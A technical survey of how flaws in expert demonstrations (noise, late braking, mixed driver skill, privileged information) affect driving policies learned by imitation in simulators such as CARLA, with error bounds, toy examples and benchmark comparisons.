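# Robustness of Learned Driving Policies to Noisy or Suboptimal Expert Demonstrations in Simulation

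## Driving policies, demonstrations and the ways a demonstration can be flawed

A driving policy is a function that turns a car's observations into a driving action or a planned path. Engineers train a learned policy, usually a neural network, instead of writing its rules by hand. The training data are usually recordings of an expert, which may be a person or a program. These recordings are seldom perfect, because drivers wobble, brake late, sit behind slow lorries and react to things that the car's cameras do not show, and the recording equipment adds errors. Researchers who study robustness to flawed demonstrations ask how much these flaws carry over into the policy's driving and which training methods prevent this. Much of this work uses simulators such as CARLA and MetaDrive, where crashes cause no real damage and researchers can repeat tests as often as they like.

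### The policy, the expert and the training

Driving policies differ widely in their inputs and outputs. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) built a policy that takes a small camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". It outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, which is negative for braking or reversing. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at the self-driving company Waymo that takes a top-down drawing of the scene instead of a raw image. A separate perception system produces the drawing, which shows lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, other road users as boxes, and the car's own recent positions as a trail of dots. The policy outputs a future path, which a controller converts into steering and braking.

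The expert is the person or program that drives in the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists a person with a keyboard or joystick, a scripted controller and an already trained policy as possible experts. In simulation, the expert is often privileged, meaning it reads exact simulator data that the learner never receives, such as the position of a cyclist behind a van. An expert that acts during the learner's training, for instance by taking over the controls, is called a teacher.

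A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and expert actions. Recording one on a real car can be quite simple. DAVE-2, the system in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), recorded time-stamped video of the road and read the human driver's steering from the car's internal data bus.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct use of such data. It is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's action as the label. The training algorithm feeds a recorded observation to the policy, compares the policy's output with the expert's action, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. The procedure relies on two assumptions that it does not check. Santana states the assumption that the expert acts optimally, so the recorded action is correct, and Codevilla and colleagues state the assumption that the observation fully explains the expert's action.

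Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward, a number the learner receives as it drives. A designer might give a small positive reward for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a collision. The return is the total reward from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function predicts a policy's return from a given situation. A car in the middle of its lane and a car half a metre from a wall and closing may earn the same reward at that instant, but the second car's situation has a much lower value. Because the reward depends on the outcome and not on resemblance to an expert, a learner can in principle drive better than the people whose demonstrations it started from. However, someone must write a sensible reward, and the learner needs somewhere to make mistakes while it learns.

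Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, so it needs no new driving during training. The policy that collected the data, good or bad, is called the behaviour policy, though the term has little to do with behavioural cloning. The logs are much like those used for cloning, but they also include rewards, which give the algorithm some basis for telling a late stop that ended in a collision from one that did not.

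### One drifting car

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right. In an open-loop test, the tester gives it images that the expert recorded from the centre of the lane and compares its steering with the expert's. Each new image is from the centre of the lane, however the policy steered on the previous one, so the error is tiny every time and the policy looks excellent.

In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's output moves the car. After a second the car is a few centimetres to the right, so the next image shows the lane from slightly off centre, and the policy again steers a little too far. Before long the wheels are on the line. The expert never drifted, so the policy has almost no examples of how to steer from there. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is called covariate shift. The next section gives bounds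 on how fast the resulting errors grow.

The usual training procedure does little to prevent the drift. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), who worked with one-tenth-scale model cars, point out in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* that behavioural cloning treats a recording as separate moments in random order. A small error that always leans the same way therefore adds very little to the training loss, although on the road this kind of error carries a car out of its lane.

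Bansal and colleagues give a clearer example of how an open-loop test can mislead. A policy whose input includes the car's own recent positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions already show the car slowing down. This works on recordings, where the expert has already begun to brake, but when the policy drives by itself, nothing starts the braking and the car never stops. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, accordingly treat closed-loop evaluation as essential for driving.

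Flawed demonstrations can also make open-loop test scores misleading. If the recorded driver brakes late, a policy that brakes in good time scores worse than one that also brakes late.

### Six kinds of flaw

In this literature, "noisy", "imperfect" and "suboptimal" refer to many different things. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, discusses under a single heading experts that solve a simplified version of the problem, noisy supervision, and drivers who choose different strategies in identical conditions. It is useful to distinguish these because a method that handles one may not help with another.

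Executed noise is random error in the action applied to the car during recording. For example, a driver with a trembling hand keeps to the lane on average, but the wheel is never quite at the angle she intends.

Label noise is random error in the recorded action that the learner has to predict. The car may have driven perfectly and only the log is wrong, for example because the software paired a steering angle with the wrong camera frame. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* describes how the company prepared recordings from driving-school cars. It aligned the other signals to one front camera by their timestamps, allowed the images a tolerance of 20 milliseconds, interpolated some of the rest and reduced everything to ten samples a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels a little over half a metre in 20 milliseconds. That tolerance is probably harmless on most roads, but it shows where label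 noise can come from. A clock that is always late by the same amount causes a different problem, because every label is wrong in the same direction and more data will not average the error away.

A suboptimal expert is one whose driving is systematically worse than it could be, as measured by the task's own score. One example is a driver who always brakes late. His recordings agree with one another, and nothing in them marks the late braking as a mistake, so a cloned policy learns to brake late too. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, call such faults structured, as opposed to random, and criticise an earlier method for modelling poor demonstrators as if they picked their actions uniformly at random. The criticism seems right for driving, since even a bad driver does not choose at random between the brake and the accelerator.

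A competent driver may also have a poor style. Someone who never overtakes will follow a tractor for ten kilometres without breaking a rule or endangering anybody, and each action is defensible on its own. But the recordings contain no overtaking, so a cloned policy has none to copy. This driver is very good when scored only on collisions, but suboptimal when travel time also counts.

Demonstrations can also come from a mix of drivers of unequal skill. Yaak's dataset is a clear example, though it comes from real roads rather than a simulator. The company fitted identical sensors to 60 electric cars at driving schools in 30 German cities and recorded them over three years. The drivers include instructors with more than 10,000 hours of teaching and learners with 10 to 50 hours of practice, performing the same kinds of task. In one clip, a learner steers jerkily to keep out of the lane of an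 oncoming truck. Yaak's description of the instructors' driving as optimal and free of mistakes is generous.

The drivers in that dataset are known. Pan and colleagues study the harder case, in which the demonstrators' skill is unknown. They define a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that a recorded action, together with its situation, came from an ideal policy. In their model, all demonstrators share the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour and differ only in the proportions of each. This assumption is convenient but fits driving rather loosely, because a driver who brakes late and one who never overtakes have different faults. The paper also uses driving only as a motivating example and runs its experiments on general control tasks.

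Equally skilled drivers can also act differently. One may pull out around a stationary bus while another waits behind it, so the data contain two different actions for the same situation.

The last kind of flaw arises when the expert decides on the basis of information that the learner lacks. A driver approaching a junction knows where she is going, and, as Codevilla and colleagues observe, the camera image does not show it. Nguyen and colleagues describe three such gaps between a privileged expert in CARLA and a learner that works from sensors:

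- The expert reacts to road users who are hidden from the learner's sensors.
- The expert knows the exact speeds and accelerations of other vehicles, and so can drive with margins that would be dangerous for a learner that has to estimate them.
- The expert follows a detailed route, while the learner gets a single target point.

A demonstration can be flawed even if the expert drives without error, because the expert may see things the learner cannot. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the learner by a parked van, the recording shows the learner a car that brakes for no visible reason. The same demonstration would be faultless for a learner that could see the pedestrian.

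A hidden variable that guides the expert is easy to confuse with random disturbance, because in both cases the learner's observations fail to explain the expert's action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two. Some variables are hidden only from the learner and guide the expert's decision, such as a pedestrian whom only the expert can see. Others are hidden from both and disturb what happens. The learner should try to infer the pedestrian from clues such as the events of the last few seconds, but it has no reason to reproduce the disturbance.

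### Noise in the car and noise in the record

Random error can move the car, enter the label, do both or do neither. That gives four combinations.

| | Label contains the noise | Label is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise moves the car** | A shaky driver, with a log that faithfully records the shaking | Deliberate disturbance, with only the driver's intended action as the label |
| **Noise does not move the car** | A faulty log of steady driving | A clean demonstration |

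The shaky driver's car wanders a little, and the learner has to predict the movements that made it wander. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) deals with disturbances of this type that persist from one moment to the next, and gives wind as an example.

Deliberately disturbing the car separates the two effects. Codevilla and colleagues added a false steering signal to the driver's own while they recorded. When the car began to veer, the driver corrected it, and the researchers kept only the driver's steering as the label. The data therefore show how to recover when the car is off its line, without including the steering that made it veer as a label to imitate. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe the same method for control problems in general,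 in which the system executes the expert's commands with added noise but records them without it.

When only the log is faulty, by contrast, the car stays on the expert's normal path, so the data gain no examples of recovery. The learner is still trained to copy wrong actions. Two papers may therefore report the same amount of "action noise" for very different conditions.

Whether a disturbance affects only the car's motion or also the label can depend on where the recording equipment takes its reading. If the label is the driver's steering command, as in *DAVE-2*, a gust that pushes the car sideways does not change the label, at least until the driver responds. If the label is the path the car followed, as in *ChauffeurNet*, the gust changes the label too.

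The four combinations classify only random errors. A driver who always brakes late intends to brake at that moment, so the error appears in both the car's motion and the log, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

Noise added to the sensors or controls at test time is a separate problem from flawed demonstrations, although papers often use the word robustness for both. Dirt on the lens or a slow steering motor disturbs a policy after training, even if its demonstrations were flawless. Tampuu and colleagues study one such disturbance, the delay between a camera capturing an image and the resulting command reaching the wheels. They address it in the training data by shifting the steering labels in time, in steps of 50 milliseconds, so that the policy learns to output the command that will suit the moment when it takes effect. The shifted data resemble a badly synchronised log, but the shift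 is intentional and its size is known. Codevilla and colleagues also alter the training data, adding blur and random noise to the camera images so that the policy generalises better, but they leave the expert's recorded actions unchanged.

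## How flaws in the demonstrations reach the learned policy

A cloned policy can drive badly because its expert drove badly, or because it copied the expert badly. Let J be the expected total cost of a drive, so that lower is better, and let "best" be the best possible policy for the task. The two causes then add up exactly:

J(learner) − J(best) = [J(expert) − J(best)] + [J(learner) − J(expert)]

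The first bracket is the expert's shortfall and the second is the imitation error. More data can shrink the imitation error but not the expert's shortfall, because the expert is cloning's only standard for good driving. The imitation error can also be negative, in which case the learner drives better than the person or program it copied.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports CARLA driving scores for both the expert and the learners, so the expert's shortfall is easy to separate from the imitation error. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. On Longest6, a benchmark of 36 routes in towns the learner had trained in, the scripted expert scored 81 and the network, TransFuser++, scored 69. If 100 counts as the best possible score, the expert's shortfall is 19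 points and the imitation error is 12. On a different set of routes, in two towns withheld from training, the expert scored 94 and the network 70, so the shortfall is 6 points and the imitation error is 24. The expert's shortfall therefore seems to account for most of the network's lost points on Longest6, but for few of them in the withheld towns. On Longest6 the network completed slightly more of the routes than the expert did (94 per cent against 90) and lost its points through infractions.

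### How errors grow with the length of the drive

The classic result on the imitation error comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

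At ten decisions a second, T = 200 is a 20-second drive. With ε = 0.001, the policy averages 0.2 errors per drive as long as it stays on the expert's path. If each error caused only one bad step, the extra cost would be 0.2. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 40, out of a maximum of 200.

The difference comes from covariate shift, since after one error the policy may get every remaining decision wrong. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, giving the policy a 20 per cent chance of getting all 200 steps wrong, or 40 wrong steps on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the average is about 19. Doubling the drive to 400 steps quadruples the worst-case bound to 160.

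The bound is tight because cloning does this badly on some problems. On most roads it does better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a milder bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If getting back into the lane always takes the expert five bad steps, u is 5 and the bound falls to 1. But here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, which ordinary cloning neither measures nor reduces. The paper's DAgger algorithm, discussed with the methods for collecting recovery data, gets expert labels in exactly those situations. The discussion of reinforcement learning covers further bounds for teachers who can take over the controls.

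*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged the usual reading of the quadratic bound. Its result, as restated in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that training uses the log loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most of the order of R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of recorded drives, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the range of the total cost of one drive.

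T does not appear in this formula, but the two results are compatible. T²ε is Tε, the expected number of errors per drive, multiplied by T, the largest total penalty a drive can receive. A longer drive offers more chances to make an error, but longer recordings also supply more labels, so Tε need not grow with length for a given number of recorded drives. In the new formula, R takes the place of the other factor, T. If every step can add a penalty of 1, R is 200 and the extra penalty still grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If the whole drive is scored only as pass or fail, R is 1 and the extra penalty does not depend on length.

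The assumptions fit driving poorly. A camera-based network cannot represent the policy of a privileged expert, and Sriraman and colleagues mention driving as a field where expert and learner may observe different things. Steering is also continuous, so a network that outputs 4.98 degrees where the expert chose 5 has chosen a different action. This makes ε practically 1 and the bound T²ε about 40,000. The bound still holds, but it is useless because the total cost of the drive cannot exceed 200.

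Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the error by distance instead, and their result is worse than quadratic. The closed-loop error can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Steering that suits one system destabilises the other, so any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert closely will fail on one of them. The limit also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because it depends on the form of the policy and not on the algorithm that produced it.

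In simulations of a system designed to be difficult, a network trained by behavior cloning with squared loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control was worse at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

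Action chunking means committing to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives worst-case error growth of 2^H over H steps for a policy that decides at every step, and roughly (k+1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions, provided the policy predicts the whole chunk well. Over 20 steps, errors grow by a factor of about a million in the first case and about 3,000 with chunks of four. A policy that chooses each action from an observation several steps old has the same advantage, so the benefit does not seem to come from the commitment itself. No drivable car would multiply its errors by a million in two seconds, so these figures are best read as a warning that low training error guarantees very little.

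### One car and five flawed recordings

A very simple car shows what each kind of flaw does. Let x be its distance in metres from the centre of the lane and u the sideways movement that the steering produces in one step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The expert steers u = −0.5x, where x is the car's offset, so the offset halves at every step. From 1 m the car moves to 0.5 m, then 0.25 m. The learned policy also sets u to a multiple of x. Least squares estimates that multiple, the slope, from recordings by minimizing the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded actions.

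Even a flawless recording can be useless here. If the expert starts exactly in the centre, every recorded offset and action is 0, so any slope fits the data perfectly. If training happens to end at a slope of +0.1, the training error is zero, but an offset of 1 mm grows by 10% at each step, reaching 12 cm after 50 steps and almost 14 m after 100.

If the expert's actions each contain a fresh random error and the log records them accurately, least squares still recovers the slope of −0.5. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is about 0.87/√n after n steps, or 0.087 after 100 steps and 0.0087 after 10,000. This does not depend on the size of the noise, σ, because more noise blurs the action labels but also spreads the car more widely across the lane, and the two effects cancel. In general, the standard error is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared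 offsets. Here the average squared offset is 4σ²/3, so the standard error is √(3/4)/√n, or about 0.87/√n.

The learner also drives better than this expert. Least squares estimates the average action for each offset, so the shaking in the expert's hand averages out to zero. An expert whose hand adds errors of 0.1 m typically wanders about 0.12 m from the centre, whereas the learner's car settles at the centre, so the imitation error is negative.

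This result depends on each error being independent of the one before. Suppose half of each error carries over to the next step, like a gust of wind that dies down slowly, and the log records the resulting movement. The estimated slope then approaches −0.2 as the recording gets longer. When the car is off to the right, the push that sent it there is often still acting, so the expert seems to correct only weakly.

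The effect of flaws also depends on how well the expert can recover from them. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert who, with probability η at each step, takes an action drawn from some noise distribution, and ask how many recorded drives a learner needs to match the same expert without the noise. In the worst case, the number grows as (1−η)^(−T) for drives of T steps, even if the learner knows the noise distribution. For T = 200, the factor is 2.7 at η = 0.005 and about 28,500 at η = 0.05. At the higher rate, only about one drive in 28,500 contains no noisy action. If a single noisy action changes everything that follows, almost none of the recordings show how a noise-free drive ends.

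In one experiment, a small language model adds up 31 numbers step by step, and once the expert makes an error, the rest of its output is random. With a 20 per cent error rate, a student trained by cloning the expert learned nothing, while a student that could query the noisy expert about its own attempts reached perfect accuracy. In driving, a missed motorway exit is closer to this kind of error than a wobble in the lane, which the next action corrects.

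The next case has only label noise, with random errors of 0.1 m in the recorded actions. Each run starts 1 m off-centre. The squared offsets are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, and their sum approaches 4/3 as the run gets longer. The standard error of the fitted slope is therefore 0.1 divided by √(4/3), or about 0.087, after one run, and 0.0087 after 100 runs. The first three steps supply 98 per cent of the information. After that the car is practically in the centre, where the correct action is close to zero for any slope, so an extra hour of smooth driving adds almost nothing. With a noisy log, collecting more off-centre starts therefore helps more than recording longer drives.

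A constant delay in the log does more damage than a random one. If the software pairs each offset with the action from two steps earlier, when the car was four times as far out, least squares gives a slope of −2. The learner's car then jumps back and forth indefinitely between 1 m on one side and 1 m on the other. With a three-step delay, each swing is larger than the last.

The most favourable kind of noise moves the car but does not alter the labels. Every recorded action is then exactly −0.5x, and any two distinct offsets give the slope exactly. The noise supplies the variety that was missing when the expert started in the centre, without making the labels less accurate. Two points are enough only because the policy is assumed to be a straight line. Real steering depends on far more than one number, so the recordings have to cover the range of situations that matter. Simchowitz and colleagues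 prove a general version of this result, in which plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and its recorded drives are spread widely enough. Zhang and colleagues cite the negative results of Simchowitz and colleagues as the motivation for changing how engineers collect the data.

None of this helps when the expert is suboptimal. Suppose the driver settles 0.3 m to the right of the centre, so that u = −0.5(x − 0.3), and the learner can now estimate a constant as well as a slope. It will estimate both correctly and also settle 0.3 m to the right. The imitation error is zero, and the whole shortfall comes from the expert. If the labels are also noisy, more data only brings the learner's offset closer to 0.3 m.

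When several drivers provide the demonstrations, squared loss averages their habits. If half of them settle in the centre and half settle 0.3 m to the right, the policy settles 0.15 m to the right. If half settle 0.3 m to the left and half 0.3 m to the right, the policy settles in the centre and drives better than any of the drivers it learned from.

Averaging demonstrations fails when the midpoint between them is dangerous. For example, half the drivers might avoid an obstacle in the middle of the lane by moving 1 m to the left, and the other half by moving 1 m to the right. If the learner predicts a movement p, its average squared loss is ½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)², which equals p² + 1. This is smallest at p = 0, which takes the car into the obstacle. An absolute loss is little better, since it is the same for every p from −1 to 1. It favours one side only when a majority of the drivers choose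 that side.

Training with a loss that allows for several options avoids the problem. For example, the policy can assign probabilities to "left", "straight" and "right" and be trained with the log loss, which is lowest when left and right each get one half and straight gets zero. The policy then passes the obstacle whether it draws an option at random or takes the most probable one. After a first step to the left, it will normally keep left, because all the recorded drivers at that offset did.

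A policy trained with this kind of loss copies bad options as often as they occur in the demonstrations if it chooses by sampling. If a tenth of the drivers clip the obstacle, the policy will clip it in a tenth of its attempts. Always taking the most probable option removes these rare errors, but it also removes rare good behaviour, such as braking for something unusual.

The recordings look the same when a single expert chooses left or right based on something the learner cannot see, such as an oncoming car hidden behind the obstacle. The policy again learns to go each way with equal probability, but now only one side is safe, so it chooses wrongly half the time. Slowing down until the road is visible would be sensible, but the expert never demonstrated this because it never needed to.

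*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) puts an upper limit on the loss from such hidden information for a learner that estimates the hidden state from everything it has observed and then acts as the expert would. If the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and 1, the learner falls short of the expert by at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that its best guess of the hidden state is wrong. For example, a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong guess on each of 200 steps gives a limit of 0.4. More demonstrations do not reduce this part of the imitation error, because the observations do not contain the missing information. In the paper's simulated walking tasks, copying a privileged expert became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as motor noise increased.

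### Averaged speeds and target points in CARLA models of 2023

Jaeger and colleagues found both averaging and an unexpected form of recovery in the then-leading CARLA models. Those models are now outdated, but few studies trace an imitation error to its cause as carefully.

TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with laser scans, averaged the speeds of the scripted expert it learned from. The expert aimed for one of four speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 in intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 to stop. TransFuser learned to predict waypoints, the positions that the car should reach at fixed times, so wider spacing means a higher speed. The speeds implied by its waypoints covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h, not just the expert's four. Approaching a green light, for example, the network slowed down, apparently because the light might change. With only one expert, the ambiguity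 came from the unknown future and not from differences between drivers. Waypoint models typically train with an absolute loss, which in theory should favour one of the four speeds over a compromise. The network compromised anyway, perhaps because a smooth function cannot easily jump between them.

The researchers then separated the path from the speed. The new version predicted the path as points at fixed distances and gave a probability to each of the four speeds. They tested it on 16 routes in towns withheld from training and averaged the results of three trained networks, each evaluated three times.

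| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with static objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path and most probable speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path and probability-weighted average speed | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Predicting a probability for each speed and choosing the most probable one made the driving worse, with nearly 80 per cent more collisions with vehicles. This is likely because the most probable speed is often full speed, even when there is a fair chance that the car will have to stop. Averaging the speeds, weighted by their probabilities, restored the driving score to the level achieved with waypoints. An average of driving on and stopping makes the car approach cautiously, whereas an average of two paths around an obstacle steers the car into it. CARLA's lanes contained no static obstacles in these tests, so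 there was little chance for this harmful kind of averaging to occur.

The leading models recovered from steering errors. A cloned policy without recovery data should drift off the road on routes of about 1.5 km, but these models mostly did not. All of them received target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane about 30 m apart. Jaeger and colleagues trained TransFuser once with target points and once with simple navigation commands like those that Codevilla and colleagues used. It completed 84 per cent of the route on average with target points and 56 per cent with commands. It never strayed from the route with target points, but strayed 0.86 times per kilometre with commands. The driving scores, 39 ± 9 with target points and 32 ± 8 with commands, are too close to show a clear difference.

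To find the cause, the researchers forced the car out of its lane. The predicted waypoints bent towards the nearest target point, although the situation was unlike anything in the training data. The expert's path always runs through the target points, so the network had learned to steer towards them, and each one brought the car back to the centre of the lane. Such resets in effect shorten the drive. If a reset every 20 steps returned the car fully to the expert's path, the 200-step drive from the quadratic bound would become ten 20-step drives, and the bound would fall from 40 to 4.

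The same habit caused serious errors when the next target point lay beyond a bend, as the car headed straight for it and cut the corner into the opposing lane. TransFuser averaged its image features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were. Jaeger and colleagues replaced this step with one that kept the layout, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. They then added training images from a second camera that was randomly shifted and turned, with the labels corrected to match, and the rate fell to 0.10. The version with commands got no further with these extra images, completing 54 per cent of the route with them and 56 per cent without.

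Target points made cloning look more resistant to drift in the 2023 models than it was, because part of the recovery came from the map. CARLA places the points exactly in the lane, and a real car would need an equally accurate map and an accurate estimate of its own position to get the same help. Target points also matter in TransFuser v6, a later version of the network, where the issue is what the expert knows about the route.

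## The simulators and benchmarks, and what their scores measure

A closed-loop driving test needs a simulator, which moves the car and the traffic around it, and a benchmark, which sets the routes, hazards and scoring. The benchmark can affect the score more than the policy does. Versions of the same network, TransFuser++, score about 85 on one set of CARLA routes and about 1 on another set in the same town, mostly because the second set has much longer routes. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine whether the same demonstrations look adequate.

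### Routes in CARLA

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, a benchmark now mainly of historical interest. The car must reach a goal within a time limit, and any collision above a fixed force ends the attempt as a failure. The policy drives between 25 pairs of start and goal points, each on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. It trains in one small town and is tested there and in a second town, in familiar and unfamiliar weather. Running a red light does not count as a failure unless it leads to a crash. On empty roads in the training town, the paper's main network succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts, yet it crossed on red at 47 per cent of the traffic lights.

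The NoCrash expert is a privileged, hand-written program. It drives at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, and it never changes lanes or overtakes. NoCrash has no task that needs overtaking, so the lack of overtaking demonstrations does not lower a cloned policy's score.

Longest6 v2 uses the routes of Longest6, which Jaeger and colleagues used, in a newer version of CARLA. It still allows training in the test towns.

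CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a public competition, is much harder. It has 38 types of hazard, including roadworks that force the car into the oncoming lane and emergency vehicles that approach from behind. The organisers supply 90 training routes in the Town12 map and 20 validation routes in Town13. The Town13 routes average 12.4 km and contain around 100 hazards each. They test driving in an unfamiliar town only if the policy has not trained on Town13.

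Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m across all the CARLA towns, each with one dangerous situation. A route counts as a success only if the driving score is perfect. The benchmark also gives separate success rates for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. These rates help in studying flawed demonstrations, because training on an expert who never overtakes should lower the overtaking rate more than the others. TransFuser++ succeeded on 67 per cent of all routes, 83 per cent of the emergency braking routes and 40 per cent of the giving-way routes.

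The effect of a small fault on the score depends on the length of the route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) cut the Town13 routes into 400 short ones with a single hazard each. PDM-Lite, a scripted expert with privileged information, scored 99 on the short routes and 40 on the long ones. An expert that keeps 99 per cent of its score at each of 100 hazards finishes with 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, so compounding could account for nearly all of the drop. For TransFuser++, which kept about 86 per cent per hazard, the same calculation gives practically zero. Long routes thus magnify the effect of small faults in a good driver, but they can hide differences between weak ones, since a learner's score of 1 can fall very little further when its demonstrations get worse.

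### Tests outside CARLA

MetaDrive generates roads automatically, so researchers can make as many as they need. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. Its expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reached its destination in 86 per cent of test drives. The paper reports the success rate separately from the cost, which rises by 1 with each crash into a vehicle or obstacle.

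Reporting these two numbers separately can reveal an overly cautious policy. Behavioural cloning reached the destination in only 57 per cent of drives and averaged 15 km/h, against 27.5 km/h for the paper's own method. Judged by collisions alone, it would seem much better than the expert, because its average cost per drive was 0.13 and the expert's was 1.26.

nuPlan builds its tests from recordings of human drivers on real roads. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule that makes them react to the car ahead. The policy receives the positions of other road users directly instead of having to find them in camera images. nuPlan is therefore a test of planning, and it cannot show what happens when an expert sees more than the learner's cameras do.

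NAVSIM also uses human recordings, but with real camera images. In its original form, the policy outputs a single four-second path, and the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The benchmark scores the path for collisions, staying on the road, safety margins and progress. This score is more informative than the distance from the human's path, because a different path can still score well. But the policy receives no new images as the car follows the path, so the test cannot reveal covariate shift.

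Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, show that a test without this feedback can miss a large improvement in driving. When they gave their planner a coarser summary of the scene, with 375 patches instead of 10,000 cells, the average distance between predicted and recorded paths hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 m, but the success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36 to 57 per cent. They suspect that the finer summary had let the planner memorise irrelevant landmarks.

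NeuroNCAP builds a model of a scene from real recordings and uses it to generate new camera images as the car moves. It places another vehicle or a stationary obstacle in the car's path and scores whether the car avoids the crash or at least slows down before impact. The policies it tests are already trained, usually on ordinary human driving. A poor score could result from flawed demonstrations or just as easily from demonstrations that contain no near-collisions.

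CarRacing is a game with one car, seen from above, on a new track each time. It divides the track into tiles, shares 1,000 points among them and deducts 0.1 points for each frame, up to a limit of 1,000 frames. A car that touches every tile within the limit scores at least 900, however slowly it drives. By convention, a policy solves the game if it averages more than 900 over 100 consecutive tracks, so this threshold does little to distinguish a good lap from a mediocre one. The game takes little compute to run, so researchers can test many combinations of settings. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, for example, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained learners on one or 20 drives from each of two experts.

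| Test | Usual expert | Does other traffic react? | Can researchers vary demonstration quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash | Hand-written program with exact simulator data | Yes | Yes, by recording with another expert |
| Longest6 v2 | Usually a scripted privileged expert | Yes | Yes, by recording with another expert |
| Leaderboard 2.0, Town13 | Each team's choice, often PDM-Lite | Yes, alongside scripted hazards | Yes, by recording with another expert |
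| Bench2Drive | Think2Drive, a privileged expert trained by reinforcement learning, or PDM-Lite | Yes, alongside scripted hazards | Yes, but the supplied data come from one expert |
| MetaDrive | Trained policy or human | Yes | Yes, for example with a half-trained expert |
| nuPlan | Human drivers | In one of its two modes | Only by selecting or altering recordings |
| NAVSIM | Human drivers | No | Only by selecting or altering recordings |
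| NeuroNCAP | None supplied | No, it follows a script | Only before the test, in the policy's own training data |
| CarRacing | Human or trained policy | There is none | Yes |

The four CARLA benchmarks score the finished policy, not the quality of the demonstrations, and none supplies good, mediocre and poor recordings of the same routes. Codevilla and colleagues explicitly excluded heavy demonstration noise from their 2019 study because they wanted to find the limits of behavior cloning with good demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning datasets such as D4RL, AD4RL and DSRL come closer to testing policies on graded levels of data quality.

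Bench2Drive results don't isolate the effect of the expert, although some teams train on Think2Drive and others on PDM-Lite. Zimmerlin and colleagues reported a success rate of 67 per cent with PDM-Lite data, twice that of the best earlier method, and partly credited the better expert, but the earlier methods also used different networks. Holtz and colleagues list a later method, HiP-AD, that reached 69 per cent with Think2Drive as its expert. Measuring the expert's effect would require training the same network on data from each.

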